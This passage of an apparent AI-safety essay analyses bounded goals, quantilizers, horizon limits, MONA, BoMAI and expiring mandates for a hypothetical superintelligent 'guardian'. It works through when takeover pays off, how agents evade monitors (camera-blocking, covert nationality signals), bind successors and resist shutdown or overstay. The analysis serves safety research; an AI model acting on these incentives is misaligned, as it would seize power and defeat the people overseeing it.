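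The definition of "enough" affects which gambles an agent accepts. Suppose an agent needs 9 paperclips and is offered a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is 10, so an agent that only needs an average of at least 9 accepts. If paperclips beyond the ninth count for nothing, the same gamble is worth almost zero, and the agent would much rather make nine. The floor mandate avoids this problem because it requires a 95 percent chance that the level will hold, so a tiny chance of extremely secure elections can't make up for a likely failure.

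However, a guardian could meet a threshold on its own confidence by avoiding bad news. One exchange in the comments is about an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below a threshold. Once it reached the threshold, it could blind itself or switch itself off so that no new information would lower its estimate. A guardian under a similar rule might stop inspecting the ballots as soon as it was 95 percent confident in them. Someone other than the guardian therefore needs to keep checking.

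An upper limit gives the agent a reason not to become a maximizer. One commenter described an agent that is satisfied only if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11. If it turned itself into a paperclip maximizer, the expected number would exceed 11, so it strictly prefers to stay as it is. Armstrong himself offered doubly bounded satisficers as counterexamples to the general claim in 2017.

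An agent can keep the expected number of paperclips under an upper limit and still sometimes build a maximizer. If the maximizer would make 1,000 paperclips, the agent could build it with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise do nothing. The expected number would then be 10, which is within the range. To rule this out, the limits have to apply to the actual number, for example by requiring a 95 percent chance that it is between 8 and 11. The agent also needs a confidence level at which it may stop, because trying to make that chance as high as possible would lead it back to recounting its paperclips.

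### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* uses ordinary behaviour as its default. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, illustrates the problem with maximizing through an agent told to win money on the stock market. A maximizer would disregard whether it caused a crash, because its utility function measures only the winnings.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, such as the plans that human officials would come up with. It ranks these plans by utility, keeps the top fraction q of them by probability, and picks one at random in proportion to how likely it was under D. If q is 1, it simply imitates the officials. As q approaches 0, it approaches a maximizer that considers only plans the officials might have chosen. For any plan a,

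probability that the quantilizer picks a ≤ D(a)/q

This guarantees a limit on the risk of harms that nobody has described. Suppose one official in 100,000 would choose a plan that seizes power. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent would choose such a plan at most once in 1,000 decisions, even if every such plan scores higher than every honest one. In that case, a maximizer would choose one every time. *Embedded Agency (2019)* compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with only one rotten apple in it.

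The guarantee applies to each decision separately. If a guardian makes one such choice a day and the risk each time is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one seizure in ten years is about 97 percent. The guardian can reduce this risk by choosing a single long plan, but then the officials' distribution has to cover ten-year plans for governing the world's ports and armies, and nobody has experience with such plans.

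A floor mandate makes q hard to choose. Suppose only one human plan in 10,000 would keep elections safe enough. A quantilizer with q at 1 percent would choose such a plan only once in 100 decisions. Finding one reliably requires lowering q to 1 in 10,000, which raises the limit on the chance of a power seizure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Keeping q at 1 percent and drawing again whenever the plan was useless wouldn't help, because this selects for plans that work, and the danger then depends on how many of those involve a seizure of power.

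Whether a quantilizer seeks power therefore depends on its base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli show that if the distribution is uniform over outcomes, a quantilizer has the same tendency to seek power as a satisficer. That result does not apply to a distribution based on human behaviour, but humans in high office sometimes entrench themselves. If one official in 200 would do so, and the resulting plans were the most effective at preventing coups, those plans would make up half of the top 1 percent of all plans. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions would come from.

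*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)* raises a different objection, that limiting how strongly an agent optimizes restricts all of its planning, so the expected loss of performance is too great for the safety gained. This objection is weaker against using quantilizers under a floor mandate, which requires only adequate performance, than against using them for everything. But it applies fully when adequate plans are as rare as in the example before last.

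### Aspiration-based designs

SatisfIA, a research project led by Heitzig, tries to do without a utility function. The agent receives an *aspiration*, a target for the average of some total, such as the number of apples it brings home. An agent with an aspiration of 14 apples must bring home exactly 14 on average, whereas a threshold would still let it get as many as it can.

The project's basic algorithm assumes that the agent has a model of the world and that the task ends after a limited number of steps. Before acting, the agent works out the highest and lowest average total that it could get from each state and after each action. This range is the *feasibility interval*. At each step it then does the following:

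1. It gives each action its own aspiration, as close to the current one as the action's feasibility interval allows.
2. It picks one action whose aspiration is no higher than the current one and another whose aspiration is no lower.
3. It chooses between these two at random, with the odds set so that the average equals the current aspiration.
4. It sees which state results and carries the aspiration over to the same relative position in that state's feasibility interval.

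In one of the project's examples, an agent can walk to a market, take public transport that arrives in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three or six apples. The expected number of apples is therefore 3 to 6 if it walks, 2 to 4 if it takes transport, and 0 if it stays at home. Suppose its aspiration is an average of one apple. It might then choose randomly between staying at home (aspiration 0) and walking (aspiration 3), walking with probability 1/3 and buying three apples when it does. This gives one apple on average, although the agent always ends up with either none or three.

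Heitzig and his colleagues prove that this works whenever the world model is correct and the initial aspiration lies within the feasibility interval. A second algorithm likewise keeps the average between two limits. The floor mandate's 95 percent fits this framework if success counts as 1 and failure as 0, because the average is then the probability of success. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation (2024)* covers targets with several criteria, which a guardian with three floors would need.

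An agent can still hit its target through extreme behaviour. The project itself warns that an agent told to restore the climate, with average global temperature as its measure, could meet the target by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Similarly, a guardian with a target of exactly 95 percent could take total control with a probability of 95 percent and otherwise let a coup end the elections.

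Many policies usually meet an aspiration, while only a few maximize a given quantity, so an agent with an aspiration can choose safer policies if it has a good way to recognize them. The project's simplest attempts at this fail. In one example, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest up to six a day. When it tries to keep its aspiration away from the edges of the feasible range, it harvests as much as it can on the first two days. When it tries to avoid extreme daily harvests instead, it does nothing for four days and has to rush at the end. When the two criteria are added together, it still harvests six apples on the first day.

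These criteria cover only one step ahead, and the project proposes others covering the whole course of events, such as how much disorder the agent could cause if it tried. It also recommends keeping some randomness instead of strictly minimizing any safety score, for the same reason Heitzig and Potham give for soft maximization. This randomness brings back the quantilizer's problem of rare disasters over many decisions.

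The project excludes the possibility that the agent gets other systems to maximize on its behalf, so it doesn't answer Armstrong's argument. It also assumes that engineers write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from whatever the agent learns. A language model has no separate decision algorithm, so people can give it a bounded target in words, but whether it keeps to that target depends on what it learned in training.

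### Whether language models keep to bounded targets

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this in four simple simulations with two small 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played each simulation ten times, for 100 steps each time. At every step, the model received the rules, the full history and its latest scores, and replied with one or two numbers.

Two of the simulations are about homeostasis, keeping a level steady as a body does with its temperature. The level drifts at random, and the model can add to it but not subtract. The model earns one point per unit added, but when the level is more than ten units from its target, the model loses ten points for every unit of the difference. A sensible strategy is therefore to add when the level is low and wait for it to fall when it is high.

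With a single level, both models mostly kept close to the target. With two independent levels, they often did well for a while and then let one drift far from its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini held both levels near their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then let the second drift upwards until it ended 227 above. In another, it began adding to the second level in amounts that mostly rose by five each time, and finished with that level 10,978 above its target and the first only 3 units off.

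That model wasn't maximizing its score. When it added 315 units near the end, it earned 315 points and lost more than 103,000 for the excess. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several possible causes, including a tendency to copy its own recent actions or to treat more as better when uncertain. The regular increases of five look more like copying. The model had a bounded target and clear feedback, but it still came to behave like an agent with no upper limit.

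In another simulation, the models had to divide ten units per step between two stocks, each of which brought smaller gains as it grew. An even split was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first stock from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units in one and 154 in the other. Adding a hint about balance to the instructions improved the results but didn't prevent such failures. In the fourth simulation, the models harvested a renewable resource. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much for the stock to recover well, while GPT-4o mini often let the stock fill up and then took too little.

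Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish these runs as examples and don't report how often each failure occurred. Without those rates, and with only two small models tested, we can infer little about how a much more capable system would perform. The runs also aren't evidence of power-seeking, since the models had no off switch to disable and nobody to overpower. They do show that a model can handle one bounded target but lose control of two, which matters for a mandate with three floors.

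The failures were also easy to detect from outside the model. In the run that ended almost 11,000 units too high, the second level was already 24 above its target at step 10, well outside the permitted band. A simple program that stopped the model whenever a level left its band would have ended the run by then. A guardian's floor needs an equivalent check, run by people who can stop the guardian without its cooperation.

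## Limiting how far ahead the guardian looks

A horizon limit removes distant years from the guardian's calculations without making its goal less ambitious. Gathering power usually means giving something up now for a later benefit, so a guardian that gives no weight to that benefit may have no reason to gather power.

To limit how far ahead the guardian looks, designers could discount future outcomes steeply, use a window that moves forward with time (like the ten-year horizon in the running case), or fix an episode, a period with a set end after which nothing counts. A fixed episode differs from an expiry date because the guardian could keep its authority after the episode ends, even though it would place no value on anything that happens then.

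METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for new models, which measures something different from these limits. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. A model that can finish a day's programming might have goals that extend into the next century or no further than its next reply.

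### Plans that the guardian will later abandon

The three rules differ in how their weights change as time passes. Below is the weight each rule gives to a point earned in year 8 and to one earned in year 12, viewed first from today and then from the end of year 5.

| Limit | Year 8, from today | Year 12, from today | Year 8, from year 5 | Year 12, from year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
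| Moving ten-year window | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed ten-year episode | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With discounting, year 8 counts about 1.5 times as much as year 12, both today and five years from now. With the fixed episode, year 8 counts on both dates and year 12 on neither. With the moving window, year 12 doesn't count today but counts fully five years from now. A guardian with such a window may therefore drop a plan even though nothing unexpected has happened, which is called *time inconsistency*.

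Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give the exact condition for avoiding it. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent gives at time k to a reward at time t. Its plans stay the same in every possible environment if and only if, for each k,

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

where α(k) is a single number that doesn't depend on t. The agent may rescale all its remaining weights, but it may not change their proportions. The result extends one that Robert Strotz published in 1955. He showed that if the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, geometric discounting is the only consistent rule. A fixed episode is consistent too, because its weights depend on the date instead.

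The inconsistency can greatly reduce the reward an agent collects. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward at any step. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent with a two-step window always sees a better reward one step ahead, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step.

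Now suppose the reward is what people gain from taking the spaceports back, which grows a little with each extra year of training. A guardian with a ten-year window would always plan the handover for the last year of that window. Anyone who inspected its plans in any year would find a handover nine years away, but the guardian would keep control of the ports indefinitely without ever planning to.

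Lattimore and Hutter point out that game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, and that this seldom seems to cause serious trouble of this kind, presumably because few strategic games reward delay in this way. Government rewards delay more often, since most reforms go better with another year of preparation. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent loses little if its weights are nearly consistent. So a cutoff does almost no harm if designers discount steeply and set it far enough away that it removes almost no weight.

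*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, because the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions. An agent that predicts them correctly can treat its later selves as other players in a game. In the waiting example, it then has two stable strategies, collecting at the first odd-numbered step or at the first even-numbered one. Either is better than waiting forever, but the agent's goal doesn't determine which it will follow. Lattimore and Hutter count this as another reason to use consistent weights.

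### Binding a later self

An agent that foresees a change in its own preferences may act to prevent the consequences. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent whose best plan scores 9. Its next self would abandon that plan halfway for another, which the present self scores at only 5, so the agent settles for a safe option worth 8. It would give up as much as one point for a way to force its next self to follow the original plan.

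A guardian with a ten-year window could face the same problem. Suppose a shipbuilding programme would lose one point a year in years 6 to 10 and gain two points a year in years 11 to 15. Today the guardian sees a loss of 5 and no benefit. At the end of year 5 it will see a loss of 5 and a gain of 10, so it will start building. Today's guardian expects this and has reason to give up almost 5 points to prevent it. It might scrap the shipyards or get shipbuilding banned by law. Either would bind humans as well as its later self.

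The guardian could also rewrite its own rule. By Lattimore and Hutter's condition, it would most prefer a successor that keeps today's weights, which count only years 1 to 10. The guardian would therefore turn its moving window into a fixed episode the first time it was free to edit the rule. After year 10, it would have no preferences about anything.

Humans might also cause the guardian to abandon its earlier plans by changing the limit during the mandate. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies agents whose discount factor changes over time. In one example, an agent can take 100 points at step 3 or 110 at step 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, it plans to wait. If the factor drops to 0.75 one step later, it takes the 100 instead.

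In another of their examples, the first player has a discount factor γ of 0.1 and knows that every later player's will be 0.8. If its successors shared its discount factor, it would stay where it was. But they would give up an immediate reward that it wants, so it takes 4 points at once and moves to a place where they will choose to stay. A guardian that learned of plans to shorten its horizon next year would likewise have reason to settle as much as possible this year. Choosing the limit at the start and leaving it alone is safer, although this makes a badly chosen limit hard to correct.

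### When a short window is long enough

Even a perfectly stable limit works only if gaining power takes too long to pay off within it. Suppose the guardian earns 1 point per step as things stand. Gaining control takes n steps, during which it earns nothing, and afterwards it earns 1 + g per step. Over a window of H steps, it earns H without control and (H − n)(1 + g) with it. Control is worth gaining when

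H > n(1 + g)/g

If control improves results by 10 percent (g = 0.1), taking over is worthwhile only when the window is more than 11 times as long as the takeover. The window must therefore be longer than 110 steps for a 10-step takeover (n = 10), or 11 steps for a one-step takeover (n = 1). The next table gives the break-even window for takeovers of different speeds.

| Gain from control | Takeover takes a year | Takeover takes a month | Takeover takes a day |
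|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 years | 101 months | 101 days |
| 10% | 11 years | 11 months | 11 days |
| 100% | 2 years | 2 months | 2 days |

If a takeover brings a gain of 10 percent, a ten-year window deters one that lasts a year but not one that lasts ten months. People set the window, but how long a takeover lasts depends on the guardian's abilities. If a superintelligence can do in a day what a government does in a year, it would need only an eleven-day window to break even.

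The formula also assumes that the guardian gets no reward during the takeover. If it can keep most options open and lose only a fraction c of its reward per step, the threshold falls to n(c + g)/g. With c and g both at 0.1, taking control increases the guardian's total reward once the window is more than twice as long as the takeover.

The formula assumes that the takeover is certain to work. If failure means that humans switch the guardian off and it earns nothing more, a takeover that would gain it 10 percent is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 91 percent, however long the window. So when control would bring only a modest improvement, people who can detect and stop a takeover may deter it better than any horizon limit.

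Steep discounting has the same problem. A guardian that discounts over an unlimited future gains from taking control when γⁿ(1 + g) is above 1, where γ is the yearly discount factor, n is the number of years the takeover takes, and g is the proportional gain. To deter a takeover with a gain of 10 percent, γ must be about 0.91 or less if the takeover takes a year, below 0.32 if it takes a month, and below one in a quadrillion if it takes a day. At that last value, the guardian would give essentially no weight to next year's elections.

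In a fixed episode, H is the number of steps that remain, so the incentive disappears as the end approaches. If a takeover takes one month and brings a gain of 10 percent, it is worth starting at any time in a ten-year episode except the last eleven months. The loss of incentive at the end helps only if the guardian hasn't already taken control before then.

A shorter horizon also changes which kinds of power are worth having. In simulations of a single agent in a maze, every junction has roughly the same POWER when γ is 0.01, because only the number of available next moves matters. As γ rises to 0.99, POWER concentrates in a few cells near the centre, from which the agent can reach everywhere else quickly. For the guardian, the equivalent of these cells might be the largest launch site or the only advanced chip factory. A short-sighted guardian would have less reason to compete for those,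 and more reason to hold whatever port or polling station was about to matter.

A guardian with a limited horizon would still prefer having options to having none. Some of the power-seeking theorems collected in Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) apply at every discount factor. The maze simulations involve only one agent with random goals, so they don't show how often a real guardian would come into conflict with people.

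### Losses too slow to count

People can lose options gradually. Suppose the number of crews able to run the spaceports without help falls by 2 percent a year because the guardian does the work. After about 34 years, half of those crews are gone. People can still switch the guardian off, but too few crews remain to keep emigration going without it.

A guardian with a ten-year window gives this loss no weight until about year 24. If training a new generation of crews takes fifteen years, by then it is too late. In general, the guardian will miss any loss that people can prevent only by starting more than H years beforehand. The fleet of 53 ships is a small example of this, since it meets its floor this year and next but can't avoid falling short the year after.

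A remedy that fits inside the window may still lose more than it saves there. Suppose the guardian could prevent a permanent loss of one point a year, starting in year 9, by giving up half a point a year for the first eight years, or 4 points in total. A ten-year window includes only two years of benefit, worth 2 points, so the guardian does nothing, even though the remedy would save 92 points over a century.

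If the episode has a fixed end, this neglect gets worse as the end approaches. In its final year, the guardian has no reason to repair a ship that will be needed the year after. It might even use up whatever it can, like the hopping robot that threw itself forward when its run was about to end.

Lengthening the window fixes the neglect but brings back the incentive to take control. Training human crews and taking over the ports would both reduce the guardian's results now and improve them later. If each improves results by 10 percent, training that takes ten years is worthwhile only with a window of more than 110 years, while a one-month takeover needs only 11 months. Any window long enough to justify the training is therefore far longer than the takeover requires. This is probably the hardest problem for horizon limits, because a superintelligence can act faster than human institutions can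 change.

### An agent in a sealed room

One way to make a short horizon safe is to ensure that nothing the agent does can affect the outside world until its horizon has passed. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) applies this principle to an agent called BoMAI, for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero. The agent's rewards for that episode are therefore settled before anyone can carry its influence outside, and it gives no weight to rewards from other episodes.

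The agent learns partly from a second person, a mentor, who sometimes chooses its actions for a whole episode. It calls on the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of calling on the mentor falls towards zero, and that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

The sealed room isn't enough by itself, because the agent has to learn how its rewards work. It might conclude that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after the episode. If nobody has tampered with the memory, this theory fits the evidence as well as the correct one. An agent that held this theory might have reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later change the number.

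To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour theories that use little memory during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a theory's initial weight by β, a number below 1. They assume that an accurate theory that tracks consequences outside the room needs more memory than the true theory does. Given that assumption, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will eventually use only theories in which the outside world can't affect its current rewards.

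The follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), looks for evidence of the memory assumption. It compares successful learning programs across simulated environments and finds that programs for larger environments tend to use more memory. The paper presents this evidence as preliminary, which is fair because tracking a larger game is very different from tracking the world outside a room.

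The theorem is still an exception to the idea that capable agents seek power by default. Its main weakness is that it shows only that the agent eventually becomes safe. The proof gives no date for this, and a takeover before then could be permanent. The algorithm also requires far too much computation for any computer to run. And an agent rewarded for convincing the operator may give answers that are convincing but wrong. Cohen and colleagues think people can discover and correct this failure by trial and error.

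A guardian can't work from inside a sealed room like BoMAI's. It has to stop coups and keep spaceports open, and those actions change the world while it is still collecting rewards. BoMAI is a better model for an adviser that drafts a plan for protecting elections and leaves people to carry it out. The adviser would have no incentive to gain power through the plan, or to make the plan work in ten years' time, except as far as the operator could judge its long-term success when giving the reward.

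### Letting humans supply the long view

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the short horizon without the neglect. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn long strategies that its designers never imagined. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the agent on each step separately:

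reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn to take a first step towards a distant goal, but only if the overseer can see why the step is a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want. They prove that at each step, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only its current state, reward and approval, while an ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence later ones. They also compare the two kinds of agent in three experiments.

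In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass them. Its code scored well on these tests but badly on a separate, thorough set. The MONA agent had a lower score in training but wrote better code.

In the second experiment, the model summarised each loan application without mentioning nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an otherwise identical English applicant's with more doubt, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality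 didn't catch it. The MONA agent did about as well as an agent could without using nationality.

The third experiment is the most relevant to a horizon limit because it varied the horizon. In a simple grid, an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a block going in, but the agent could block the camera with one block and then score with both. An agent that optimised over a single step did the task properly. Agents that optimised over more steps were more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, although even with large errors some horizons gave good results without cheating.

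These environments are small and were designed to encourage cheating, and two of them last only two steps. They show that the mechanism works but don't establish that it would work on a superintelligence.

The overseer's approval would solve part of the guardian's problem with slow losses. An overseer who understood that crews were disappearing could approve of training today for the sake of year 34, so the guardian wouldn't need to value year 34. The guardian would still miss any slow loss that the overseer missed. Farquhar and colleagues accept a similar limitation. They doubt that a MONA agent would have found move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players before they recognised it as brilliant.

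The approval also has to be based on a forecast. When the researchers based it on what happened after a second, fixed model made the loan decision, the agent learned to signal nationality to that model, and the cheating returned. A guardian's overseers would therefore have to judge each step before seeing its results. They could learn from past results, but they couldn't reward a particular step for turning out well. The guardian would still have reason to mislead them about its current proposal.

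MONA doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step, which is the n = 1 case again. Farquhar and colleagues say that a step must be safely smaller than whatever the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. They add that this may be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, though how severe is unknown. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation that July, so giving agents a bounded task doesn't by itself keep them within its scope.

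If the horizon is lengthened to several steps, rewards beyond it can still affect what the agent does now. The agent's present choice depends on what it will do at the next few steps, and those later choices will depend on rewards beyond its present cutoff. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less dangerous than ordinary long-range planning, but they say its effects are hard to predict.

### Why a short-sighted agent might still act for later

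Training an agent on short-term rewards doesn't guarantee that it will reason short-sightedly. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI alignment, makes this distinction and describes several ways even an agent that cares only about the present might act for the future.

Its main example is a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 points from it in the next episode. An agent with γ at 0 should press the button. Refraining would mean giving up reward now for reward later, which the essay says is also what an agent does when it behaves well in training in order to act differently afterwards.

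The agent might refrain if it believes that its earlier selves reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, they probably pressed too, and it ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, they probably refrained, and it gets 0. Its choice can't change what they did, but under some theories of decision-making it should refrain anyway, because its choice is evidence of what agents like it do.

Suppose a guardian has a one-year horizon, and maintaining its control reduces this year's reward by 5 percent, while control inherited from last year adds 10 percent. It should let the control lapse, since the benefit of maintaining it goes to next year's guardian. But if it thinks that guardians who maintain control are the ones who inherit it, it will give up the 5 percent every year.

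Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance it is already past that step has a selfish reason not to press. An agent might also wonder whether an earlier version of itself is simulating it to decide whether it should exist, and defer to that version's wishes to improve its chances of existing.

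The last problem the essay raises is that short-sightedness limits when results count, but not which results the agent wants. For any sequence of actions, there is some short-sighted goal that it would serve. For example, a guardian with the goal "control every port this year" would be dangerous every year. The essay considers the more elaborate goals of this kind unlikely in practice, because there is no obvious way training would produce them.

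As a remedy, the essay suggests building agents that refuse all such bargains with their past and future selves. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, already meets several of the requirements. One commenter argues that current training methods also push reward-seeking agents towards refusing, if they encounter suitable situations in training. However, an agent that refuses these bargains sometimes does worse than one that accepts them, and the essay predicts that an agent using causal decision theory would notice this and rewrite itself. Designers would then have to prevent the guardian from changing how it reasons as well as how far ahead it looks.

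## Mandates that expire

Unlike a horizon limit, an expiry date ends the guardian's authority without changing its values. In the running case, the guardian with a ten-year term still cares what happens in year 11, although it will have no authority by then.

### Four ways to end a mandate

The simplest expiring mandate ends on a fixed date. Anyone can check whether the date has passed, and the guardian can't move it without changing the mandate. But the date stays the same whatever the circumstances, so the guardian's authority might run out in the middle of a coup.

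A mandate that ends with an event can fit the circumstances better than one that ends on a fixed date. For example, it might end once humans have run every port and every election for two years without help. But the guardian greatly influences when that happens. If it prefers to stay, it only has to train people slowly or keep some essential job for itself.

With renewal by vote, the guardian's authority lapses unless people extend it. If people could instead dismiss the guardian at any time, it would stay in power until they did. Renewal gives the guardian a reason to campaign, and it could do so very effectively if it ran the world's communications.

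The last form is gradual handover, in which the guardian gives up one function after another. People find out whether they can manage each function while the guardian is still there to help. A guardian that wanted to stay would hand over the spaceports first and the armies' communications last, and so keep most of its real power until the final year. People should choose the order themselves, starting with the functions they would need to enforce the rest of the handover.

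All four forms end the guardian's right to act without removing its ability to do so. The day after the mandate ends, the system still has the skills to run the ports and may still have the passwords.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel sketched a temporary guardian of this kind in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He wanted to delay the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence with unpredictable results, until people understood how to bring about a good one. His nanny would be more intelligent than humans by about as much as humans are more intelligent than apes, and it would have worldwide surveillance and a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include ending disease and scarcity, blocking technologies that threatened its other goals, and avoiding anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

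That list also requires the nanny to hand over the world within 200 years to an AI more intelligent than itself, so humans don't get control back. Goertzel says the number is arbitrary. The word "within" suggests that the nanny could leave early, but he accepts that if people learned to build a safe superintelligence after only 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. If nobody has solved the problem after 200 years, he suggests launching the nanny again for a couple of hundred more, perhaps with a better condition for ceding control, but he doesn't say who would decide.

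The abstract of his later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for a nanny that prevents the Singularity "eternally" as well as one that only delays it. According to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, the nanny's role could end at a set time, when a set of conditions is met, or never.

The nanny has to stop technologies that would interfere with its work, and it has to hand over to a more intelligent AI, which somebody must first build. These goals could easily conflict, because almost any prototype of the successor could look like a threat. Goertzel's safeguard is to make the nanny open-minded about whether it has misread its goals, though he admits that it could misread this instruction too. He offers only "Oops" in reply to a scenario in which someone notices a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when people could no longer undo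 their mistake.

Goertzel argues that the nanny would have no reason to change its goals and overstay, because the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology and not intelligent systems in general. That is a fair point, but the nanny could overstay with its goals intact. If it could end more disease by staying another century, whether it left would depend on how much weight it gave the instruction to leave relative to its other instructions, which Goertzel's sketch doesn't specify. LessWrong reports a broader criticism from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that building a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems involved in building a friendly superintelligence.

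### What the guardian cares about after the date

If nothing after the last day of year ten counts for the guardian, it has no reason to overstay, provided the cutoff is a fixed calendar date. But if the guardian earns a point for each open option in each year *it holds office*, a second ten-year term is worth up to 30 more points, which gives it a strong reason to get one.

Even with the right cutoff, the guardian will neglect whatever people need only after the date, as it would near the end of a fixed episode. In the shipping example, 50 ships and five yards are enough to keep emigration at its required level. Ships built in year ten enter service in year 11, so they are worthless to the guardian. If closing the yards would free workers to make the year-ten elections even slightly safer, the guardian will close them. The fleet then falls to 45 in the first year after the guardian leaves.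 Even if people reopen one yard a year, they won't have 50 ships again for another nine years.

Now suppose the guardian does count the years after it leaves, with γ at 0.999. Its whole term is worth at most about 30 points. If it could keep options open 1 percent better than its successors, the difference would be 0.03 points a year, or 30 points over the whole discounted future. The guardian would therefore value a tiny, permanent advantage over its successors as much as everything it achieves in office.

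The guardian may still go, because staying by force would close one of the three options on its list, the option to switch it off. The table below gives the points the guardian might expect in each later year, if the option to switch it off counts as open once it has gone. The probabilities are invented.

| At the end of year ten, the guardian | Elections | Emigration | Off switch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
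| Leaves | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 2.80 |
| Stays by force | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Leaves after binding its successors | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1 | 2.94 |

The guardian's best plan is to leave on time after making sure its successors can't do much differently. It might get a law passed that only a unanimous vote of all nations could repeal, or build ports that reject any order to close. It would stay by force only if it couldn't bind its successors and expected them to keep elections and emigration open less than 49 percent of the time. But if the off switch weren't on the list, staying would be worth 1.98 and binding its successors 1.94, so it would stay.

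The guardian's concern for the future also leads it to train crews and keep the shipyards open. Designers can't remove one motive and keep the other by changing how much the guardian cares about everything after the mandate expires.

They could let the guardian count a short period afterwards, such as years 11 to 15. Closing the yards would then lose it about 5 points, because emigration would be below its required level in all five years. Binding its successors would gain only 0.14 points a year, or 0.7 in total. If getting the binding law passed would lose it one point, the guardian keeps the yards open and doesn't pursue the law. This seems better than either extreme, but the guardian would still bind its successors if doing so lost it fewer points than it gained, and a superintelligence might find many ways to do that.

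Another approach is to let the guardian care about the whole future but forbid it to prolong its own authority. If it obeys this rule, it leaves on time no matter how badly it expects people to manage without it. But then the rule makes it leave, and the date only determines when. A rule against resisting dismissal would work equally well on any other day.

The rule also covers less than it seems to:

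| Act before the date | If nothing afterwards counts | If later years count | Does a ban on prolonging its authority forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect the ships in year ten | Yes, for any small gain now | No | No |
| Train human crews | Only if it pays off by year ten | Yes | No |
| Pass a law that is nearly impossible to repeal | Only if it helps by year ten | Yes, if it expects successors to do worse | No |
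| Build another system to take over | No | Yes, if it expects people to do worse | Only if the ban covers successors |
| Refuse to hand over | No | Yes, if it expects people to do much worse | Yes |

A broader rule could forbid any act whose effects outlast the mandate, but almost everything useful has such effects, including training the crews. A more practical rule would require that an ordinary majority be able to undo whatever the guardian has set up, within a fixed time and without the guardian's help. This would rule out the law and the self-running ports but allow the training. It would also rule out some good things that nobody can undo, such as sending settlers to another star.

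### Paying an agent to accept its ending

A rule has to hold against everything else the guardian wants, so some researchers have tried to design agents that don't mind when they end, usually with an off switch instead of a date. *Corrigibility* (Nate Soares and colleagues, 2015), as summarized in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), requires such an agent to let its programmers alter it or turn it off, avoid manipulating them, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' control as the system develops.

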